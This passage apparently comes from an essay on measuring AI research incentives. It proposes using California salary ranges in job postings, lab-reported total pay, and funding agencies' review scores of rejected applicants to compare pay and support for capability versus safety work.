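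These proposals don't cover pay. Job advertisements in California have to include a salary range, so an archive of postings could show whether pay was rising faster for capability jobs than for safety jobs. The ranges leave out company shares, so labs would also need to report average total pay for each group. For the university test, funding agencies would have to let researchers see the review scores of the applicants they turned down.
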